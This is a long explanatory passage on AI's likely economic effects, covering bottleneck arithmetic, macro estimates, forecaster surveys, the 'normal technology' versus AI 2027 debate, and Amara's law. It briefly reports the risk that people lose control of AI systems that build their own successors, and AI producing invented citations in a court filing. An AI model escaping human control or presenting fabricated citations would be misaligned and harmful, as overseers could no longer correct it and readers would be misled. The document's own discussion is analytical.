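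A very large effect on productivity would be easy to see, even in poor data. Furman told the seminar in July that some people in Silicon Valley hope for productivity growth of 10% a year. At that rate, output per hour would rise in one year by about as much as it has in the past four years.

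## Why can a very capable technology add little to total output?

For output per hour to grow by 10% a year, AI would have to speed up most of the steps in most kinds of work. If it speeds up only some of them, the remaining steps, called *bottleneck tasks*, soon take up most of the time and limit the whole process, so better AI hardly raises output.

### The arithmetic of a bottleneck

Suppose a consultancy spends 100 hours on each report: 40 on drafting and 60 on interviewing clients, checking figures and getting approval. With AI, the staff draft ten times as fast. A report now takes 64 hours, so they can write 1.56 times as many. If drafting took no time at all, a report would still take 60 hours, and they could write only 1.67 times as many. In general, when a share s of the work becomes k times faster and every step is still necessary:

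output is multiplied by 1 ÷ ((1 − s) + s/k)

The consultancy gets most of the benefit from the first tenfold improvement in drafting speed. However much faster drafting became after that, output would rise by less than 7%. The consultancy would gain far more if AI could help with more of the work. If 80% of the work became ten times faster, the same staff could write about 3.6 times as many reports.

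The formula assumes that people can move the hours they save to the remaining steps. If only the partners may approve a report and they already work full time, drafts will pile up and output won't rise. But the share s can also grow if AI learns to check the figures or the firm drops some of the approvals.

### More code, slightly more software

Two studies quantify Narayanan's impression that programmers write far more code with AI but release only moderately more software. Programmers save their changes in small bundles called commits. They combine these into pull requests, which colleagues review. Eventually they publish a release, the version that people install.

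*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) uses data on more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website for storing and sharing code. It compares each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similar developer in the same week a year earlier. Those who had adopted every generation of tool, from autocomplete to agents that work alone, produced about 17 times as many lines of code. Their commits rose by 180%, the number of projects they worked on by 50%, and their releases by only 30%. Demirer told MIT Sloan, his university's business school, that developers report doing in minutes what used to take a day.

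Developers chose when to adopt the tools, and some may have adopted them because they expected to be busy. That could inflate all the figures, but it doesn't easily explain why the increase shrinks at each stage.

Demirer and colleagues explain the shrinkage with the *elasticity of substitution*, which measures how easily one input can replace another. An elasticity of zero means extra code is useless without extra human effort, while a value well above one means plentiful code can largely make up for missing effort. They estimate it at 0.25. In their model, if the supply of code became unlimited while human effort at the next stage stayed the same, that stage's output would be multiplied by 1 ÷ (1 − θ)^(1/3), where θ is the weight of code in that stage. With an illustrative weight of 40%, output would rise by about 19%. The consultancy could gain 67% because its staff moved from drafting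 to the other steps, whereas this calculation assumes that nobody moves.

Another bottleneck may arise after software is released. Across four app marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's, Demirer and colleagues found a broad increase in new apps from mid-2025 but no increase in how much people used new apps in their first three months. The extra apps may be low quality, or people may need more time to find them. The data cannot distinguish between these explanations and exclude software that companies write for their own use.

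He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, studied one mid-sized software company. In June 2025 its chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of pull requests per engineer within a year. By April 2026 the average had risen from 21.2 a month to 44.3. When the researchers compared developers with their coworkers in the same months, their main estimate of the gain associated with AI was smaller, at 1.46 times. Because the company paid for unlimited use of AI tools, the researchers regard its results as closer to an upper bound than to an industry average.

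The typical pull request became larger, so engineers probably didn't meet the target just by splitting their work into smaller pieces. The study does not measure what the extra code was worth to customers. The gain was 44% in codebases started since 2022 and a statistically uncertain 12% in older ones. American factories similarly found electric motors easiest to exploit in new buildings.

The company's total pull requests tripled while its pool of reviewers grew by half, so each reviewer had about twice as many. The company coped mostly by automating reviews, which raised s in the formula. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that AI reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%. Engineers did not have to reverse a larger share of changes, which is mildly reassuring, although reversals are a crude sign of bad code.

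### Acemoglu's estimate

Economists often use Hulten's theorem to estimate how improvements in individual tasks affect the whole economy. In an efficient economy, a small cost saving in one activity raises total productivity by the percentage saved multiplied by the activity's share of the economy. If road haulage is 3% of the economy and becomes 10% cheaper, total productivity rises by 0.3%.

In *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), the MIT economist Daron Acemoglu applied the theorem to AI. He started from an estimate that AI could affect 19.9% of the work in the American economy. He then used a study of image-recognition systems, which had found that automation would pay for itself in about 23% of the cases where it was possible. For the saving, he averaged the results of two early experiments with AI, which had found gains of 14% for customer-support staff and 40% for people doing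 writing tasks. The average is a saving of 27% of labour costs, which make up a little over half of the total cost of these tasks.

- Share of the economy affected: 19.9% × 23% ≈ 4.6%
- Average saving in total cost: 27% × 53.5% ≈ 14.4%
- Gain in TFP: 4.6% × 14.4% ≈ 0.66%

The 0.66% is the gain over a decade. MIT Sloan reports that the corresponding boost to GDP would be closer to 1%. If 4.6% of the work becomes 14.4% cheaper, the bottleneck formula gives a gain of 0.67%, almost the same as the 0.66%. For changes this small, the result hardly depends on how easily one task can replace another.

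The method is sound for small changes, but the inputs are out of date. The two experiments used chatbots and assistants from 2023 or earlier, and a study of image recognition is a poor guide to where a language model would pay for itself. TIME later reported an estimate by Anthropic researchers that the models available by then could add 1.1% a year to TFP if they spread fully within ten years, which is more in one year than Acemoglu's total for the decade. The researchers inferred time savings from people's conversations with Claude, and the typical task was about five times faster. Field trials have found much smaller gains, perhaps because a conversation doesn't show how long the person later spent checking and correcting the result.

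### The same sum with larger inputs

Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, a working paper from the Anthropic Institute, use a version of Acemoglu's sum to build three scenarios for 2030:

TFP gain ≈ labour's share of income × share of tasks AI affects × share of that work done with AI × gain per use

Labour's share is 60% in every scenario. The gain per use is expressed in logarithms, so 0.45 means a task becomes about 57% more productive. In the substantial scenario, the calculation is 0.6 × 0.30 × 0.40 × 0.45, or about 3.2%, and the exact solution is slightly lower.

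| In 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks AI affects, share of the economy's total | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Share of that work done with AI | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Gain per use (logarithm) | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.80 |
| TFP, compared with no AI | +0.7% | +3.1% | +13.4% |
| GDP growth over the previous year | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Unemployment rate | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

The modest scenario produces almost exactly the gain Acemoglu estimates, but by 2030 rather than over ten years. Each of the three inputs is about 2.5 to 3 times as large in the extreme scenario as in the modest one, so their product is about 20 times as large. Economists who agree on the method can therefore still reach very different results.

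This calculation also helps explain why AI's effect is hard to find in productivity statistics. For mid-2026, Korinek and colleagues estimate that AI affects 14% of tasks and that people use it for 10% of that work, so it is involved in about 1.4% of the economy's work. With gains per use between 0.30 and 0.45, AI would have added only 0.25 to 0.4% to TFP so far.

Better models raise the share of tasks that AI can affect and the gain from each use, but they do not automatically raise the share of work done with AI. The extreme scenario requires this last share to rise from 10% to 60% in three and a half years.

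GDP grows much faster than TFP in that scenario because machines take over work from people and firms build many more machines. The capital stock ends up 56% larger than without AI, and the owners of capital receive almost all of the extra income. Total labour income is about the same as without AI, since workers get 45% of an economy that is 32% larger.

Korinek and colleagues attach no probabilities to the scenarios. Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?* compares the modest scenario to the internet and describes the extreme one as probably driven by AI that improves itself. The working paper assumes a larger gain per use instead of modeling that self-improvement.

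### Weak links, checking and demand

Charles Jones, a co-author of the scenarios, is known for the theory of weak links, in which output depends on the tasks that people or machines do worst. The theory assumes that plentiful output from one task cannot make up for a shortage in another. Demirer and colleagues, summarising this literature, write that completely automating some tasks gives only a finite gain if the tasks complement each other.

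Weak links limit the total gain from automating office work, but that gain could still be large. About 62% of American workers have the office, professional, managerial and sales jobs that Korinek and colleagues classify as cognitive. If AI did all of that work instantly and the workers moved to other jobs, output could rise to about 2.7 times its present level under the bottleneck formula. Spread over 20 years, that would add roughly 5% a year to growth. The limit therefore doesn't rule out rapid change in the next few years.

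The economic historian Carl Benedikt Frey expects AI to create a bottleneck of its own. Frey (2026) points out in *AI Productivity Growth Won’t Match the Computer Revolution* that AI, unlike a spreadsheet, can make up answers that are plausible but wrong. Someone accountable for the result has to check it, and needs the expertise that AI was supposed to replace. Frey calls this extra work a "verification tax". In April, the New York law firm Sullivan & Cromwell had to answer for a court filing in which the opposing lawyers had found invented citations.

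If checking the AI's drafts takes the consultancy 20 extra hours per report, each report takes 84 hours instead of 64, and output rises by 19% instead of 56%. If checking takes 36 extra hours, output does not rise at all.

Frey cites a trial in which experienced programmers took about 19% longer with AI, but they used tools from early 2025. Demirer and He and their colleagues found increases with later tools, so the trial is a poor guide to programming now. Frey's argument is stronger in law or medicine, where no quick test can show that an answer is right. The argument assumes that people will still do the checking, and the software company that automated most of its code reviews is an early counterexample.

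In *Why we won't live in an 'AI economy'* (Bennett School of Public Policy, 2026), the Cambridge economist Diane Coyle considers what people will want once AI has made some things cheap, and gives the example of light. In the mid-19th century a person had to work about three hours to pay for an hour of comfortable reading light. By the late 20th century it took less than half a second. Electricity generation is now only about 2% of British GDP, and printing is 0.5%. Both are essential, but neither drives growth any longer, because making light or books even cheaper would save people very little.

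If AI makes legal letters almost free, people will probably want more of them, but only up to a point. They will spend the rest of what they save on other things, and growth will depend on how quickly those improve. Coyle's argument assumes that AI won't make cheap most of what people still want. She guesses that human relationships and trust will become more valuable. The argument is weaker if AI also finds cures or new materials that people would pay a great deal for, and she thinks its potential for discovery is immense.

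All these limits depend on some essential work remaining slow or human. In the formula, the ceiling on output is 1 ÷ (1 − s) times the present level, which is 10 times if AI can speed up 90% of the work without limit and 100 times if it can speed up 99%. If AI can do everything, there is no ceiling. Growth could then reinforce itself, because an economy could use its output to build more AI workers, which would produce more output and more inventions. This can't happen at present because firms can build more machines but cannot manufacture the people to work with them.

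Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, who study the economics of AI, reviewed the arguments for such "explosive growth", far above recent rates. Karger and colleagues report that the pair put the odds of it at roughly 50% by 2100 if someone develops AI that can broadly replace human labour. They don't go higher because regulation, physical limits or problems in controlling AI could prevent it. Their estimate assumes that AI can broadly replace labour, and Frey and the weak-links theorists doubt that the replacement will be complete.

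### What economists and forecasters expect

Karger and colleagues asked people to forecast growth for different levels of AI capability. Between October 2025 and February 2026, they surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI experts from companies and policy institutes, 38 superforecasters (people with a measured record of unusually accurate forecasts) and 401 members of the public.

The survey described three scenarios for AI in 2030. In the slow one, AI is a capable assistant that can do half of the freelance programming jobs that take a person a day. In the moderate one, it can do almost all of the jobs that take a person five days. In the rapid one, it does most mental and physical tasks better than people, and at least as cheaply and reliably. On average, economists gave these scenarios probabilities of about 39%, 47% and 14%.

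| Median forecast of annual US GDP growth | 2025–29, all things considered | 2025–29, if progress is rapid | 2045–49, if progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.3% | 3.5% |
| AI experts | 2.5% | 3.7% | 5.3% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 3.7% | 4.0% |
| General public | 2.4% | 3.5% | 4.5% |

Most official and private forecasts for the same years are close to 2%, so economists do expect AI to add something to growth. But even if machines outperform people at most tasks, the economists' median forecast is well below Anthropic's extreme scenario, in which growth averages about 7% a year from 2024 before reaching 15.4%. Economists most often cited slow and uneven diffusion, and many mentioned electricity and personal computers. They also cited ageing populations, trade wars, and shortages of energy and chips.

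Their answers to other questions suggest a further reason. In the rapid scenario, the median economist expected generative AI to assist with about 24% of working hours in 2030, up from about 3% in 2024, and TFP growth to rise from 1% to 2% a year. Using those figures in Korinek and colleagues' calculation gives a gain per use of about 0.4, no more than some field trials have already found. That seems low for AI that outperforms people at most tasks. The estimate is rough because it combines medians from separate questions and treats an hour assisted by AI as equivalent to a task performed by AI.

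Karger and colleagues found that disagreement about how likely rapid AI progress was explained only 0.3% of the variation in economists' growth forecasts for 2030. About 79% came from each economist's own uncertainty about growth within a scenario, and another 16% came from disagreement about how fast the economy would grow in the same scenario. They concluded that this contradicts the economist Tom Cunningham's 2025 argument that people disagree about AI's economic effects mainly because they disagree about how fast AI will improve.

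The survey has weaknesses that could affect this result. Economists may have imagined different machines when they read the same description, so what looks like disagreement about economics may be disagreement about the technology. The survey also showed historical growth rates next to the questions, which may have pulled the forecasts towards those rates. Only 121 of the 4,866 experts contacted ended up in the final sample.

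The 0.3% is also small partly because these economists expect rapid progress to change growth little. A quarter of them gave the rapid scenario a probability of 6.7% or less, and another quarter gave it 20% or more. If rapid progress adds about 0.9 percentage points to growth, that 13-point gap in probability changes the overall forecast by about 0.1 points. If rapid progress instead meant growth of 15% a year, the same gap would change the forecast by about 1.7 points.

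## Could AI spread faster than earlier technologies did?

Many economists expect only modest growth even from machines that outperform people at most tasks. The reason they give most often is that new technologies spread slowly, as electricity and the personal computer did. If AI reaches offices and hospitals faster than those did, their forecasts are too low.

Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that there is such a route. Their best-known opponents are the AI Futures Project, whose scenario *AI 2027* describes AI systems taking over AI research and then improving very quickly.

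### Four stages, four speeds

In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish four stages: AI methods improve, companies build products with them, people start using those products, and organisations and laws change as a result. A breakthrough can improve the methods overnight without speeding up the other stages. In a later World Bank talk based on the essay, Narayanan gave a measure and some obstacles for each stage.

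| Stage | Example | How to measure it | What slows it down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Methods | Language models | Benchmarks | Researchers crowding around popular ideas |
| Products | An AI code editor | Trials with professionals | The gap between what a model can do and what it does reliably |
| Early adoption | People making simple apps with AI | Surveys | Learning, safety |
| Adaptation | Extreme personalisation | Economic indicators | Changes to organisations, laws and norms |

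Benchmarks, the standard tests of AI models, measure only the first stage. GPT-4 reportedly scored in the top 10% on the American bar exam, but the exam tests the ability to recall and apply memorised information, which is what language models do best. The legal work that would matter most if AI could do it, such as preparing a court filing, is hard to score because it has no single right answer. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that the easier a task is to test, the less it resembles professional practice. One of their examples is now out of date. In April 2025 they described AI's impact on real software engineering as apparently modest, but AI now writes most of the code at some companies, although releases have risen far less.

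Safety is the main obstacle to adopting AI in high-stakes work. Narayanan and Kapoor had earlier listed about 50 uses of software that predicts what will happen to individuals, such as whether a defendant will reoffend. Most of it relied on simple, decades-old statistical methods, and none of it used the designs behind today's language models. More complicated models can fail in ways that testing doesn't reveal. The software company Epic sold hospitals a tool for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, that looked accurate in internal tests. In hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so its test results partly reflected diagnoses that doctors had already made.

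The need for safety also slows learning. The program AlphaZero learned chess in a few hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars improved through a similar loop, in which better software made it safe to drive in harder conditions, and driving in those conditions produced better data. That took more than two decades because each round could move only to slightly harder conditions than the last.

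The AI Futures Project replies that the world imposes no such limit, since teenagers learn to drive in a few months. Today's software needs too much data, and later AI may need much less. This is a good point about how fast AI could learn, but a weaker one about how fast it could be proven safe. Suppose a regulator wants evidence that a car has fewer than one serious crash per million miles. That takes about three million miles without a serious crash, however fast the software learned. A fleet of 1,000 cars could cover the distance in a month at 100 miles a day each, but the regulator would first have to let 1,000 unproven cars onto the road.

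### Doctors who did not wait for the hospital

*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (AI Futures Project, 2025) argues that Narayanan and Kapoor are looking at the most cautious users, when the boldest ones determine how fast AI spreads. A hospital that wanted a sepsis tool had to hold meetings, pay millions of dollars and train its staff, while a doctor who wants a second opinion can simply ask ChatGPT. The paper cites a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, and another in which AI use among legal professionals rose from 19% to 79% in a year. One member of the project, a doctor, says that a growing number of colleagues type in a treatment plan and ask the AI what they have missed.

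Narayanan and Kapoor reply that most tasks in a risky profession are not risky. In a survey by the American Medical Association, most doctors used AI, but the uses counted included transcribing dictated notes. Only about 12% asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before.

The 76% and 12% figures are hard to reconcile unless the first survey defined clinical decisions very broadly. Both are about two years old. The AI Futures Project is still right that individuals can bypass the slow purchasing that Evans describes, but they can't change their organisation alone. A doctor who checks a plan with a chatbot still sees patients in the same appointments, and the hospital bills for them in the same way. The patients may get better care without the hospital treating more of them.

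Attackers don't have to persuade an organisation of anything, as Kapoor and Narayanan point out in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026). They apply their argument about slow diffusion to jobs, not to misuse. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) reports that the company's model Mythos Preview found more than ten thousand serious vulnerabilities in important software in its first weeks on a security project. The hard part is now patching them fast enough. Forecasts of slow change therefore deserve less confidence for computer security than for hospitals.

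### Is AI more like a motor or a new employee?

Factory owners who bought electric motors eventually had to rearrange their factories. AI may require less reorganization, because it can follow written instructions and use software that a company already has. The AI Futures Project compares it to a paralegal whom a lawyer consults, and a law firm can hire a paralegal without changing its offices.

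The comparison with workers fits "strong AGI" (artificial general intelligence) best. In Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (2025), both camps use the term for "humans in the cloud", AI systems that can learn a job, adapt and work together at least as well as top people. Companies already know how to take on workers, which could help them adopt such systems.

Such systems might even install themselves. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report from the research organisation RAND, describe the argument that very capable AI could adapt to each company and solve the problems that hold up its own deployment. (Language models did most of the drafting of that report, under the direction of RAND's staff, so it is a small example of its own subject.)

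Narayanan and Kapoor think the worst obstacles lie outside the AI system, so improving its design can't remove them. American air traffic control still uses mid-20th-century technology, despite the obvious drawbacks. An AI system could probably write much of a replacement, but it couldn't approve the budget or take responsibility for the switch to the new system. Much of an organisation's knowledge is also unwritten, so AI may have to learn it separately in each company, and companies may refuse to share the data.

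At the software company that set out to double its pull requests, AI helped much more in new codebases than in older ones. This is some evidence that AI doesn't fit into existing work as easily as a good employee would. But good employees also struggle with old code, and models have improved since the study ended in April.

Competition could speed up adoption. A company that takes ten years to reorganise may not survive if a rival does it in two, and Sarma and colleagues note that governments may feel the same pressure from other governments. Narayanan and Kapoor object that competition can also cancel out the gains. If both sides in a lawsuit use AI to write longer briefs, the judge has more to read and the case isn't resolved any sooner.

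New firms also need time to grow. Esposito and Zhang cite studies in which generative AI raised the number of new firms by 10 to 20% in the industries where it is most useful for starting a business. But industries more exposed to language models have not gained more jobs at new workplaces than other industries, according to payroll data up to the first quarter of 2026. After the PC arrived, newer firms took about two decades to become major employers.

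*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a critical essay from 2026, makes the more basic objection that slow adoption is evidence about institutions, not about what they are adopting. Its author considers electricity a poor comparison because earlier technologies assisted human thought, while AI imitates it. The author prefers to compare AI with search engines, social media and smartphones, which took off in years rather than decades. The essay may well be right about AI's eventual importance, but the speed of institutions is what matters for the next five years. The author also concedes that Narayanan and Kapoor are "probably closer to right than wrong" on whether the labour market will be unrecognisable in 2035.

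### How fast is AI spreading?

A popular chart shows ChatGPT reaching 100 million users in about two months, much sooner than Instagram or Netflix. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that many people will try an app with enough publicity, and that two months is too short for them to change how they work. A year later, ChatGPT apparently had 200 million users, compared with the 700 million it would have had at its initial pace.

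A fairer comparison starts each technology at the same stage. Esposito and Zhang count from the first usable product. They date the PC from 1977, when the Apple II and two rivals went on sale; the commercial internet from 1995; and generative AI from February 2019, when OpenAI announced the language model GPT-2. They then use surveys that asked employed adults whether they used the technology at work.

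| Technology | First usable product | Share of employed adults using it at work |
|---|---|---|
| Personal computer | 1977 | 25% after 7 years, 37% after 12, 46% after 16 |
| Internet | 1995 | 16% after 2 years, 26% after 5, 42% after 6 |
| Generative AI | 2019 | 33% after 5 years, 45% after 7 |

By this count, generative AI has spread about as fast as the internet and more than twice as fast as the PC. Its lead over the PC may be even larger, because the early surveys covered computers of any kind and so counted some workers who used mainframe terminals.

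The comparison with the internet depends heavily on the starting date. Very few people used GPT-2 at work. If we count from the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 instead, generative AI took about three and a half years to reach 45%, while the internet took six to reach 42%. Counting from a later date also makes the PC's spread look faster, but still slower than AI's. Three years after IBM released its PC in 1981, 25% of workers used a computer. So AI is spreading at least as fast as any of these technologies if we count everyone who uses it at all.

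In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it took up only 0.5 to 3.5% of working hours. The study behind these figures estimated that this use raised labour productivity by 0.125 to 0.875 percentage points, which implies a gain of about 25% for each hour of use. Narayanan and Kapoor note that a PC was expensive while a chatbot can be free, and think it quite possible that people adopted PCs much faster than generative AI once intensity of use is taken into account. The surveys in the table can't settle this, because they asked workers whether they used a computer, not for how long.

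For electricity, intensity of use can be measured by the share of factory power that came from electric motors. Esposito and Zhang put that share at a tenth in 1904, eight years after the first long transmission line, from Niagara. The comparison with AI is rough, since a share of power is not the same as a share of working hours, but on this measure AI's early progress looks much less exceptional.

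The AI Futures Project considers time spent using a technology a poor measure of its importance. The average person spends only a few minutes a week on Amazon, yet Amazon changed shopping. A tool that does an hour's work in a minute would also add little to the total hours of use. The group prefers to measure how much people are willing to pay for AI, which has grown unusually fast. That is a reasonable alternative, although companies often pay for software their staff barely use.

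One case supports both sides. In 2025, almost a year after OpenAI released "thinking" models, which reason at length before they answer, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT's users chose one on any given day. Use of these models rose dramatically after OpenAI released GPT-5, which switches to a thinking model automatically. Users had been slow to change their habits, as Narayanan and Kapoor would expect, but OpenAI removed the obstacle with one update. It could do this because the obstacle was a menu in its own app. A supplier can't change a client's approval process in the same way.

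### Inside an AI laboratory

Someone who depends on a tool would have to relearn the job to give it up, unlike someone who has only tried it. Many engineers at Anthropic now seem to depend on AI in this way. One told the company in 2026 that they hadn't written any code themselves for about five months.

In May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic added to its main codebase. The share was in the low single digits before February 2025, when the company released its coding agent, so the change took about 15 months. American factories took decades to make a similar switch to electric power.

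An AI laboratory is probably the easiest place in the economy to make such a change. The staff build the tool and understand it, and nobody has to sell it to them. Much of their work is in software, where they can test the result at once. The figures show how fast adoption can be when most of the usual obstacles are missing, but they are weak evidence of how fast an insurance company would adopt AI.

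It is less clear how much more Anthropic's staff get done. The typical engineer added eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the real gain. In March, 130 research staff estimated their output with the best model relative to working without AI. The median estimate was about four times as much, which Anthropic thinks is also somewhat too high. There is good reason to distrust such self-reports. Sarma and colleagues point out that the programmers whom AI slowed down in the trial Frey cites, run by the AI evaluator METR, believed it had made them 20% faster.

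Claude has improved fastest at research tasks with a fixed goal. Anthropic gives each new model some code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run faster. The best result averaged about three times the original speed in May 2025 and about 52 times by April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach four times the original speed. In another experiment, agents worked on the open AI safety problem of how a weaker model can supervise a stronger one. Two researchers had closed 23% of the gap between the worst and best possible results in about a week. The agents closed 97% in a combined 800 hours, using about $18,000 of computing. However, people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the solution didn't transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

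Choosing what to do next is harder for AI models. Anthropic found 129 moments at which one of its researchers had made a poor choice, and asked models what they would have done. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, judged the best model's suggestion to be better than the researcher's choice 64% of the time. This sample favored the models because it included only researchers' mistakes. In 127 cases where the researcher had chosen well, the models did better only about 20% of the time.

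Even at Anthropic, engineers could not review code as fast as Claude wrote it, so the company now has an automated reviewer read each change before it goes in. In a check of past incidents on the company's website, the reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs that caused them. Few banks could or would want to change their controls that quickly.

### If AI research speeds itself up

The AI Futures Project's scenario depends at first on adoption by AI laboratories, governments and armed forces, and hardly at all on adoption by businesses such as insurance companies. If laboratories automate their own research, each model could help to build a better one, which is called recursive self-improvement. A few firms could then produce far more capable systems while most companies were still learning to use the old ones. In 2025 the group expected this process to begin within two to ten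 years.

In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, the journalist Derek Thompson (2026) regards this possibility as the main challenge to the normal-technology view. He finds that view consistent with the economic record so far, since growth is average and unemployment is below 5%. He also quotes a forecast by Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, of a 60% chance of recursive self-improvement by 2028. Anthropic itself says this isn't inevitable.

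Narayanan and Kapoor reply that AI research is nowhere near this point, because many fundamental problems remain and researchers tend to herd around fashionable ideas. They wrote this in 2025, and Anthropic's results make it less convincing now. They also argue that a laboratory can't overcome the external limits on AI by designing better models. They admit that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI achieves recursive self-improvement.

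In the July 2026 keynote, Narayanan defended the framework only as long as no such discontinuity occurs, but he also argued that no laboratory milestone would suddenly put everyone out of work. These statements are compatible only if a discontinuity would still leave people time to respond. He also urged AI researchers to set boundaries on what they hand over to AI, which assumes that they will have some influence over those decisions.

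Anthropic expects something similar for daily life. The company writes that even if AI development became fully automatic, no amount of intelligence could reveal what a drug does over decades of use without waiting, or make an election happen sooner. Such bottlenecks would set the pace at which most people felt the change. Anthropic also warns that people could lose control of systems that build their own successors, which would be a major change whether it happened quickly or slowly.

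Both camps expect AI's role in research to grow gradually, but gradual change can still be very fast. The AI Futures Project compares it to the face of Mount Everest, which is continuous but dangerously steep. Sarma and colleagues quote AI researcher Paul Christiano's definition of *slow* takeoff, in which the world economy doubles over four years, growing about 19% a year, before it first doubles in a single year.

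Sarma and colleagues also describe a middle position. AI could take over research completely and still need a decade or more to become far more capable than people, because the remaining progress might depend on hardware, data or theoretical insights that it can't speed up. If so, the laboratories could automate their research soon, and the next five years could still look fairly ordinary.

### What both camps expect before 2029

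In July 2025, members of both camps spent two days at a workshop looking for near-term predictions on which they strongly disagreed and, to their surprise, found none. The joint statement that followed, which Asterisk published in November, says that AI will be a normal technology until strong AGI arrives, but that things would not be normal at all if companies developed and deployed strong AGI within the next decade.

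They disagree about how likely that is. Narayanan and Kapoor think strong AGI would have to learn from long experience in the real world and so could not emerge from a laboratory ahead of everything else. The three signatories from *AI 2027* gave median dates of 2030, 2033 and 2035.

Both camps thought AI could match or beat human experts on most existing benchmarks by 2027 or 2028 and still fail to book a flight to Paris on an ordinary website in 2029. They expected the world of early 2029 to look basically as it does today, with people still doing most jobs.

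Two parts of the statement already look too cautious. One is that AI will not be able to discover new science independently in early 2029. As *AI is Not Normal Technology* points out, an OpenAI model has since disproved a central conjecture in discrete geometry, which counts if mathematics is a science. The other is that AI won't be able to work on its own for long periods before strong AGI. In May 2026, Google announced that a team of its agents had built an operating system for $916.92. In the newsletter that grew out of the Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Kapoor, Narayanan and three colleagues criticised the announcement because the "single prompt" ran to many thousands of lines and because students often write simple operating systems as coursework, so the agents could have copied one. But they accepted the result as further evidence that agents can do certain kinds of work for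 very long periods with little or no help.

Both errors were underestimates of AI capability. The prediction that people will still do most jobs has held up so far, as Narayanan and Kapoor would expect, but it covers another two years.

### What would separate the two views?

The most direct test is to compare firms that redesigned their work around AI with firms that only gave their staff AI accounts. If the second group gains nearly as much, AI fits into existing work as a new employee would, and the analogy with factories fails. Researchers would have to account for well-managed firms being more likely to redesign their work.

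Regulated professions offer another test, provided that surveys record which tasks people use AI for. A rise in the number of doctors who use AI would prove little, since they could all be using it for dictation. If, within two or three years, hospitals began to let AI choose treatments without a doctor's approval, that would contradict the prediction that AI will spread slowly in high-stakes work.

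According to a reader's comment on *Is AI as Normal Technology a Misnomer*, a forum discussion, Narayanan said he would significantly revise his view if a fairly general personal assistant worked out of the box in 2025 or 2026. Whether an assistant meets that test depends on how reliable it must be to count as working. One that booked nine flights in ten correctly would impress a reviewer, but a travel agent with the same error rate would lose the job.

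Sarma and colleagues suggest two signs that should make governments reconsider long timelines: AI that can complete software projects lasting several weeks without help, and AI that substantially automates more than half of AI research. Anthropic's 80% figure doesn't meet the second condition, because writing code is only part of research, but it suggests that the threshold may be close. Laboratories have no standard way to measure how much of their research is automated, and each may be reluctant to publish figures that its rivals keep secret.

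In Esposito and Zhang's model, a large improvement in AI's efficiency cuts paid hours by 4.6% almost immediately if it reaches the whole economy at once. If it spreads over seven years, hours fall by only about 0.2% before recovering. American payroll data up to early 2026 show no sudden drop, so an abrupt shock of that size has not happened. The fall on the slower path would be too small to see in these data, so it could not be told apart from no effect at all.

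## Do people overestimate the short run and underestimate the long run?

Amara's law is the maxim that people overestimate a technology's effect in the short run and underestimate it in the long run. Anyone who expects a few dull years of AI, followed by changes that nobody can foresee, is close to repeating it. The law fits the case for boring change because it suggests that excited forecasts for 2028 are too high, without implying that AI will matter little in 2045. The evidence for it is weaker than its popularity suggests, although most people who quote it assume that history has proved it.

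### An old maxim with a movable date

Roy Amara was president of the Institute for the Future, an American think tank. It is unclear when he made the remark. Paul Saffo, who worked for Amara from 1984, told Matt Ridley in *We overestimate the impact of innovation in the short term but…* that it probably first appeared in a report from the 1960s or perhaps the 1970s. Futility Closet's *Amara's Law* dates it to 1978. Saffo recalled that Amara considered it an observation rather than a law and was uncomfortable having it named after him.

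The computer scientist J. C. R. Licklider made nearly the same point in *Libraries of the Future* (1965), writing that people tend to overestimate what they can do in one year and underestimate what they can do in five or ten. He called this "a modern maxim", so it was presumably already familiar. Bill Gates's version contrasts two years with ten, and the quotations website WIST (2023) dates it to 1996.

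These versions disagree about where the short run ends. According to Licklider's maxim, people expect too little of the next eight years. Ridley thinks they expect too much of the first ten years, get it about right at 15 and expect too little at 20, which would make an eight-year forecast too high. Anyone who chooses the dividing line afterwards can make the maxim fit almost any forecasting record.

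### What an S-curve can and cannot explain

The pattern can arise from simple arithmetic, even if nobody is unduly excited. Suppose the share of people using a technology follows this S-curve, where t is the number of years from now:

share = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−0.3(t − 15)))

Suppose about 1% of people use a new technology today, half will use it in year 15 and almost everyone will in year 30. A forecaster expects everyone to use it within 40 years and spreads the growth evenly, at 2.5 percentage points a year. The forecast for year 5 is 12.5%, but the actual share is 5%. Actual use overtakes the forecast soon after year 12, and by year 20 the forecast is 50% and the actual share is 82%. The forecaster overestimates the short run and underestimates the long run, as in Amara's law, just by assuming that adoption follows a straight line instead of a curve.

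Other forecasters looking at the same technology would make different errors. One might see the share growing by about 35% a year and expect that to continue. Another might expect the share to keep rising by a third of a percentage point a year, as it is doing now.

| Year | True share | Forecast: 2.5 points a year | Forecast: 35% growth a year | Forecast: today's yearly increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
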